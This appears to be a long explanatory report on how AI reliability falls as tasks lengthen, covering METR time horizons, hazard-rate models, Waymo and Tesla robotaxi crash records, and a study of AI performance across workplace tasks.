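Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models, couldn't add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. Among models that reasoned first, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the formula held exactly, Gemini's step accuracy would have been 99.81% and GPT-5's 99.99%, so a gap of 0.18 percentage points would explain why GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers.

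Newer models need written reasoning less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which OpenAI's September 2026 model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model probably completes half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the uncertainty ranges from eight minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such models to reach tasks of about seven minutes by 2028.

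Adding numbers is still a poor stand-in for most work. A few lines of code would do it perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. Their measure also doesn't count noticing and fixing mistakes, which a worker can often do. If a system makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the system can manage 693 steps instead of 69. LeCun's formula leaves out such corrections, so its forecast is too pessimistic for any system that can check its own work.

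### METR's time horizons

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time. A system with a 12-hour horizon may finish in far less than 12 hours, because the 12 hours refers to how long the task takes a person.

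Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and a program scores each answer. METR had engineers try each task, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get a valid human time this way and used an expert's figure. It then ran each AI system on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

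ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *P* is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* is the system's ability, and *β* sets how much its odds of success drop each time the task's length doubles. *P* is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

A single scale like this lets METR compare systems that no ordinary test could cover together. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original suite combined 66 tiny tasks, which took people 1 to 30 seconds, with much harder ones, including research problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours. The tiny tasks could measure the abilities of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

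Most of these rounded figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

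METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days using the old tasks. The recalculation raised the estimated horizons of GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

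METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. At one doubling every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system can do and others that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR most often has to guess the human time for these long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

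Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, among shorter tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming that every doubling of time adds the same amount. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

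This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part. Most of the flat stretch lies between GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and o1's of 40, and on Lee's figures the horizon doubled about every six months over that range. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the systems were on the steeper part of the curve, and the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. So the flat stretch can't explain why the horizon has grown faster since 2024.

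In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If these people were all slow by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that grow with task length would change it, and METR has the fewest measured human times for the longest tasks.

Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges this too, since a program must be able to score every answer and the tasks involve no other people or AI agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success in real work only on tasks of about 16 minutes, based on OpenAI's own data, or about 9 minutes, based on Google's. He also adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for impossible requests and faulty tools.

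METR's newest update addresses part of this complaint. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

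Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The compounding argument barely applies to such failures, because a system could carry out every step of a test design correctly and still have chosen something not worth testing.

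### Do AI systems have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer but doesn't explain why. In May 2025 Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* offered the simplest explanation: a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in the next stretch if it hasn't failed yet, would then be constant, like that of a radioactive atom, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. A system with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

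This is the same formula, *p*^*t*, with each minute of human work as a step. It also explains why a system that can do a day's work is less likely to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Ord's model predicts that a system's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's original study, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is well within the margin of error.

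In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea that the hazard rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*), where *T* is the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if *k* is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found *k* to be significantly below 1 for every AI system, with most values near 0.6. Newer systems had longer horizons but about the same *k*.

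The table compares both versions with measurements from METR's old suite.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80%, constant hazard | Predicted 80%, *k* = 0.6 | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

The constant-hazard model fits the oldest of the three systems best and fits Opus 4.5 badly, since that system's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. But a *k* of 0.6 doesn't explain that result either. Ord had expected Hamilton to find a much lower *k* for Opus 4.5, and was puzzled that it was close to the other systems' values. Noise may explain this, since the old suite had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours.

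METR's data can't show whether a falling hazard rate means that systems become less likely to fail as they work through a task, because the data compare short tasks with long ones and don't record when a system went wrong. Ord had pointed out in his first essay that a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose a system has a constant hazard rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the harder half and eight hours on the easier half. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate would then imply 34% of two-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks, but the system completes 45% and 36%. At four hours it fails nearly every harder task, so almost all its successes come from the easier ones, where its hazard rate is lower.

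Human success falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Hamilton's estimate of *k* for people is about 0.37. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes, but here too a mixture could explain the slower decline, because METR pooled testers of different ability.

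### What higher reliability costs

Employers seldom want a worker who fails half the time. Under a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine makes it ten times shorter again. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the loss is greater, because more of the failures then come early. For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two versions give:

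| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 min | Under 1 second |

If horizons keep doubling, systems can still meet higher standards of reliability, but later. Ord calculated that with a doubling every seven months and a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the delay would be about a year and a half, or two and a half years if *k* is 0.6. METR originally found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost exactly the same rate, as should happen if newer systems reduce the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task.

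Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well enough to choose between these columns. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord still leans slightly toward Hamilton's curve, which he finds more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The human figures are a reason to distrust Hamilton's curve for very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a *k* of 0.37, it implies that people reach 99% success only on tasks that take them less than a tenth of a second. Competent people plainly do better than that. Either the curve is wrong at that length, or some of the testers' failures had little to do with skill, such as misreading the instructions. If the same is true of AI's failures, the last column of the table is too pessimistic. Running the same task repeatedly tests reliability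 more directly than extending a curve this far.

### Does human level require faster-than-exponential growth?

A horizon that doubles at a steady rate will eventually pass any given length, but it will never be infinite. Suppose human-level performance in software means succeeding at tasks of any length that people can complete. Then however many times the horizon has doubled, people can finish some longer task that the system usually can't. On this definition, AI can reach human level by a particular date only if its horizon grows faster than exponentially. METR's scale lends itself to this argument because METR times its tasks from successful human attempts, which makes people seem to have no limit.

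A horizon can become infinite in finite time if each doubling takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. At a steady four months per doubling, the horizon would double only ten times in those 40 months, growing about a thousandfold.

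Doublings could plausibly get easier. A system that goes from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks has to learn to plan, track its progress and check its results, while going from one month to two may require few new skills. If a system caught nearly all its mistakes, the length of a task would matter less and less. In the earlier example, catching 99% of mistakes instead of 90% would raise the 50% length from 693 steps to about 6,930.

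But the definition is stricter than most people need. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take a little over two years. A 40-year career, at 80,000 hours, is only about 12 doublings away. Steady exponential growth would reach tasks of either length, at least at a 50% success rate.

People also fail at long tasks, so a fairer comparison sets a system's success rate against a person's at each task length. If Hamilton's values are right, a system with *k* = 0.6 will always do worse than people beyond some length, because its success declines faster. Each doubling of its horizon makes that length about six times longer but never removes it. If its *k* fell to the human value of 0.37, however, the system would do better than people at every length as long as its horizon was longer than theirs. A system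 with a finite horizon can therefore match people at every length, but only if its success declines more slowly, and *k* has hardly changed so far.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made the clearest forecast of faster-than-exponential growth. One of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, the LessWrong user tdko called this strong evidence against the curve in *tdko's shortform* and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, and at the end of the year Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes. But on the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so the curve's forecast was only a few months too early.

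That is a smaller miss than tdko had reason to expect, though METR had changed its tasks in between and Mythos Preview was at the limit of what the new tasks could measure. The curve also soon predicted much longer tasks. By Naam's account, it implied that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months. He reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the most capable models available.

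The shorter doubling times since 2024 fit continued acceleration, but they also fit a single change from one steady rate to a faster one. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its score, would take up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies can multiply their spending on it quickly only while that share is small. After that, it can grow only about as fast as their total spending on computing.

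Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives more direct evidence on whether doublings become easier as tasks get longer. If they did, the curve of difficulty would flatten out at the long end. Its only flat stretch is from 2 to 30 minutes, and after that it rises in a nearly straight line. The evidence for the longest tasks is thin, but so far it doesn't suggest that the next doubling will be easier than the last.

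Training could make it harder to keep doubling the length of tasks AI can complete. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check an answer immediately. A company can score a ten-minute programming task thousands of times a day, but it may have to wait months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

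## Self-driving cars as a test of the last few percent

Driving is a long task in which a single mistake can cause a crash. It also has the longest public record of machines that worked in demonstrations years before they worked in service. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software for five years, rode around Palo Alto in an early car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close to ready.

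He told this story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and explained the long delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, he said, and every further nine takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, and more remained. If the team's effort was steady, the system's failure rate fell by a factor of 2.5 to 4 each year, which matches the constant-ratio curve.

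Other engineers think each added nine of reliability takes more work than the last. In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives two rules of thumb: each nine takes as much work as the last, or each takes ten times as much. The second is closer to what a long tail of unrelated cases would produce. Kelly puts Waymo's spending so far at about $25 billion, without giving a source. If that money bought five nines at equal cost, the sixth would cost another $5 billion. If each nine cost ten times as much as the last, the sixth would cost about $225 billion. Kelly expects another $25 billion and at least a decade, which fits neither rule.

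Karpathy had been more favorable in a January 2024 essay that used self-driving as a case study for AGI. He counted Waymo's paid driverless rides in San Francisco as full automation, which he said had taken about a decade to go from demonstration to product. In the interview, he refused to say that self-driving had taken a decade, because he didn't consider it finished. By then he meant self-driving at a scale where people no longer need a driver's license. His two assessments differ mostly over which task the cars have to do.

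### From demonstration to service

People who had seen the demonstrations usually predicted that self-driving cars would arrive sooner than they did. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Five years later, Waymo was giving rides to selected volunteers around Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel. In April 2019, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road by the following year. He later told investors that Tesla's service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. When that date passed, the robotaxis were still operating only in Austin, as Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*.

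Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The company reached its first million miles without a human driver in early 2023, and had two collisions in those miles that Waymo (2023) considered serious enough for a police report. Its 2026 pace is over 4 million miles a week, or a million miles in less than two days.

Waymo's ridership grew about fivefold a year between May 2023 and April 2025, then only doubled over the next eleven months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 to 250,000 in the first period, and suggests that they were likely to reach a million by early 2026 if the growth continued. In March 2026 there were 500,000 a week, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

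By September 1, 2026, Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Bloomberg's estimates put at least 2,600 of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger's German version, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its fleet was then about 4,000 cars. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

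Most of Waymo's rivals never got this far. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Apple and Argo closed theirs, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo's record on the last few percent is therefore the record of the company that did best.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

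| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records and are weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. It covers only five of the 13 areas, and none of the five gets much snow.

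Outside studies found similar results. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The Institute's study is the more independent of the two, because Waymo's partner in its insurance research is the reinsurer Swiss Re.

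One weakness of the injury comparison is that driverless cars are often empty, so there is nobody inside who could be hurt. In Jang's sample of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, about half the cars had no passenger. Among crashes that met a fixed threshold for severity, Jang found that 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. But these percentages only describe how bad a crash is once it happens. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. Empty cars probably account for some of the advantage in injuries but little of the advantage in airbag crashes.

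The number of nines depends on whether we count miles or trips. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers complete 99.9996% of miles without one, but only 99.996% of ten-mile trips. Waymo's lead over human drivers is nearly the same in either unit, at about three-quarters of a nine for injury crashes and 1.3 nines for serious ones.

On mapped city streets in mild climates, a self-driving system now crashes less often than human drivers do. This is evidence against the prediction that rare, strange situations would keep self-driving cars below human level there. It doesn't show whether the cars can do everything a driver does, because they can fail without crashing.

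### Tesla's record

Tesla is trying to reach the same goal with a cheaper car that relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also carry radar and laser sensors. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo got an early start because it could use so many sensors, but that he expected the industry to eventually look more like Tesla.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene. From July to November it reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000. Jacobs compares that with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, after adjusting for unreported crashes. The comparison is probably too harsh on Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact that few drivers would mention. But the employees may have prevented some crashes.

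In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That distance is too short to show much about safety. Human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's figures, and a fleet with the same rate would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash. By early September Tesla's total had passed a million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), which is less than a hundredth of Waymo's total.

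In September Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater built for driverless service. It crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* reports that only four of these cars were driverless. Those four were moving at under 5 mph, and nobody was hurt. The other four were test cars with a person supervising, and one of them hit another vehicle at 53 mph in Philadelphia.

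One critic, Motorhead (2026), argues from federal data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's crashes have grown faster than its miles driven, both for the robotaxis and for the driver-assistance software in customers' cars. Harder driving could explain some of the increase, since city streets rose from 36% to 42% of the miles that customers drove with the software. But highway crashes in which airbags deployed also rose by 160% in a year.

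### Does each nine take the same work?

Karpathy's claim is hard to test because nobody publishes how much work is involved. Waymo's published crash rates also pool all its driverless miles, including those driven by old software. But subtracting Waymo's totals through December 2025 from its newer totals gives rough figures for the first half of 2026. These figures exclude Atlanta because the older totals don't include it.

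| Four cities | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 54 (0.59 per million) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28 per million miles) | 30 (0.33 per million) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

Injury crashes became about 18% less frequent and airbag crashes about 16% more frequent. Chance could easily produce either change. Waymo recorded no serious crashes over that distance, which is encouraging, but fewer than two would have been expected at the earlier rate. The count also leaves out cases for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report.

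The table does rule out a rapid fall in all crashes. The newer miles came about a year after the older ones, on average. If Waymo's injury rate had fallen by a factor of 2.5 in that time, the slower pace implied by Karpathy's account of Tesla, there would have been about 26 injury crashes instead of 54. Waymo's advantage over human drivers has also changed little over a longer period. A peer-reviewed study that Jang cites found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%.

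Waymo's software may still be improving despite this, because other people cause many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. In Jang's sample of the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Better software can prevent some of these crashes by braking more gently, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. The total crash rate may therefore level off even while the software makes fewer and fewer mistakes.

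Waymo can also use an improvement in its cars' driving either to have fewer crashes on the same streets or to start driving on harder streets at about the same crash rate. An expanding company will do some of both, but only the first lowers its published crash rate.

Each additional nine of reliability would take ten times as many miles to confirm as the last, even if it took no more work to achieve. According to The Technium, human drivers cause a fatal crash about once per 100 million miles. A fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Showing that its rate was ten times lower would take 3 billion miles, or more than 14 years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions can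 be compared much sooner. However, a car could get better at avoiding minor collisions without getting better at avoiding fatal crashes.

People once tried to measure progress with disengagement reports, in which companies testing in California list the times a car's software gave up control or a test driver took over. These reports are weak evidence because cautious drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, companies apply different rules about which takeovers count, and easy roads lead to fewer takeovers. Waymo's figure fell from about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, but it greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco that year, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean its software got worse.

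### Rare cases that still appear

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around one, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation. The school district in Austin then counted about 20 similar violations there. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported more violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

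Waymo's cars failed in a different way on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many of the cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights and blocked traffic. They usually treated a dark light as a four-way stop, as intended, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came too slowly. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, but only another blackout of that size can really test the change.

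Crash rates don't capture failures of this kind. These failures also show why a fleet's average failure rate can mislead, because hundreds of cars running the same software can get stuck for the same reason at the same time, while a confused human driver usually blocks one lane.

Karpathy distrusts remote help more than any other part of the service. He told Patel that companies had in some sense moved the driver out of passengers' sight, though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Kelly's stronger claim, that Waymo has one remote worker for every car, is almost certainly wrong. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, when it had about 3,000 cars. Cruise's cars seem to have needed much more help. Its chief executive said in 2023 that they were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

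The role of the remote workers matters as much as their number. Waymo's answer queries sent by the car and can suggest a path, while the software keeps driving. Tesla's remote workers can steer the car themselves, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while they were steering. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

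### Cost, regulation and unfinished software

Slow expansion alone doesn't prove that the software isn't ready. Karpathy thinks Waymo has so few cars mainly because they aren't economical yet. A shortage of vehicles can't explain the small fleet, because in 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler but had only about 2,000 on the road seven years later. By March 2026 its cars were each giving about 24 paid rides a day, but they drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

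Regulation limits some expansion. California requires Tesla to keep human drivers in its cars. Tesla plans to build a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029, but Soha reports that European Union rules allow only 1,500 driverless registrations a year for each model. But regulation doesn't explain why Tesla kept employees in its cars in Austin throughout 2025, when Waymo was already carrying passengers there with nobody at the wheel.

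Cost is harder to separate from reliability, because a company can often make up for software that isn't reliable enough by paying for extra sensors, detailed maps or remote staff. A car that needed none of these would be cheaper, so some of what looks like an economic obstacle is due to the software's remaining unreliability.

### How far the analogy reaches

A car in traffic has to act within a second or two, and nobody can undo a collision. Much office work leaves time to find and fix mistakes. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write and six minutes to check, and a machine's drafts are good enough nine times out of ten. If the person checks every draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, each report takes an average of 12 minutes of human time instead of 60, a saving of four-fifths. A car that needed its driver in one trip out of ten, without warning, would save the driver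 almost no time, because the driver would have to come along on every trip.

Karpathy told Patel that serious software needs the same care as driving, because a single security hole can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel replied that people make a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that a programming agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. He added that an agent writes code so fast that it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. Karpathy said software engineering is in some ways harder than driving, because it is much broader.

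Patel also suggested that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing, whereas today's AI models start with much of both. Using them in a new field might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Waymo later showed that expanding to a new city can be quick. In July 2026 it was still preparing to run its cars without a human specialist in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, and by September 1 it was selling driverless rides in all three. Karpathy only partly accepted Patel's argument, because language models still make many mistakes and he doubted that they generalize as well as Patel assumed.

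He granted that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. A company can offer a new AI model to millions of customers without building a car for each one. But he expected office work to have its own versions of the remote operator and the traffic cone on the hood, along with disputes over insurance and legal responsibility.

The comparison with self-driving cars fits office jobs best when nobody can catch a mistake before it does harm. A bookkeeping program that drafts payments for a person to approve can be useful even while it makes frequent errors, but one that sends the money itself has to be nearly as reliable as a self-driving car.

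## Whether abilities improve together or one at a time

Self-driving companies have spent decades on a single task. A checklist of human abilities contains many tasks, so the time needed to complete it depends on how much learning one task improves performance on others, an effect called transfer.

Suppose a list has 1,000 tasks that machines can't yet do, and developers can work on 50 of them a year. If every task needs its own fix, they will finish in 20 years. Now suppose that each fix also solves half a percent of the remaining tasks. The first fix then solves about five extra tasks, and developers can finish the whole list with about 360 fixes, in just over seven years. Progress still slows, from 266 tasks in the first year to about 60 in the seventh, because each fix solves fewer extra tasks as the list shrinks.

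### Thousands of workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech studied how AI improves across ordinary work and contrasted two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, a new model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, such as those that take a person about an hour, while its results on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly change. In a rising tide, each new model gets somewhat better at tasks of every length.

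The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, which lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10% on 63% of them, and these were kept. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Each example went to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

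People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. The study collected 60,845 ratings.

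Abilities seem to improve together in these results. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the models' success rate falls only from 60% to about 53%. The researchers ran the same calculation on METR's data and got a slope four times as steep, so the same tenfold increase would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were similar in most groups of occupations. Larger models did better than smaller ones released at the same time, but mainly on short tasks.

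Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference. The workers estimated task lengths themselves, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers think the most likely reason is the kind of work. METR's software tasks mostly have definite right answers, while a manager may accept many different versions of a memo.

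The format may also have contributed. Each example had to contain everything the model needed in about 150 words, and answers could not exceed 700 words. A task may take a worker ten hours because she has to search through files and wait for colleagues to reply, and the study had to leave those parts out.

### How fast the tide is rising

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. For tasks between five minutes and 24 hours long, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, each tenfold cut in failures, such as going from 90% to 99% success, would take 3.3 halvings, or about 7 to 9 years.

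The study also projects success rates for 2030. The ranges in the last column reflect differences in task length, from about six minutes to five days.

| Standard | Answers that met it, all models | Time for failures to halve | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 50% | 2.3 to 3.1 years | 85–96% |
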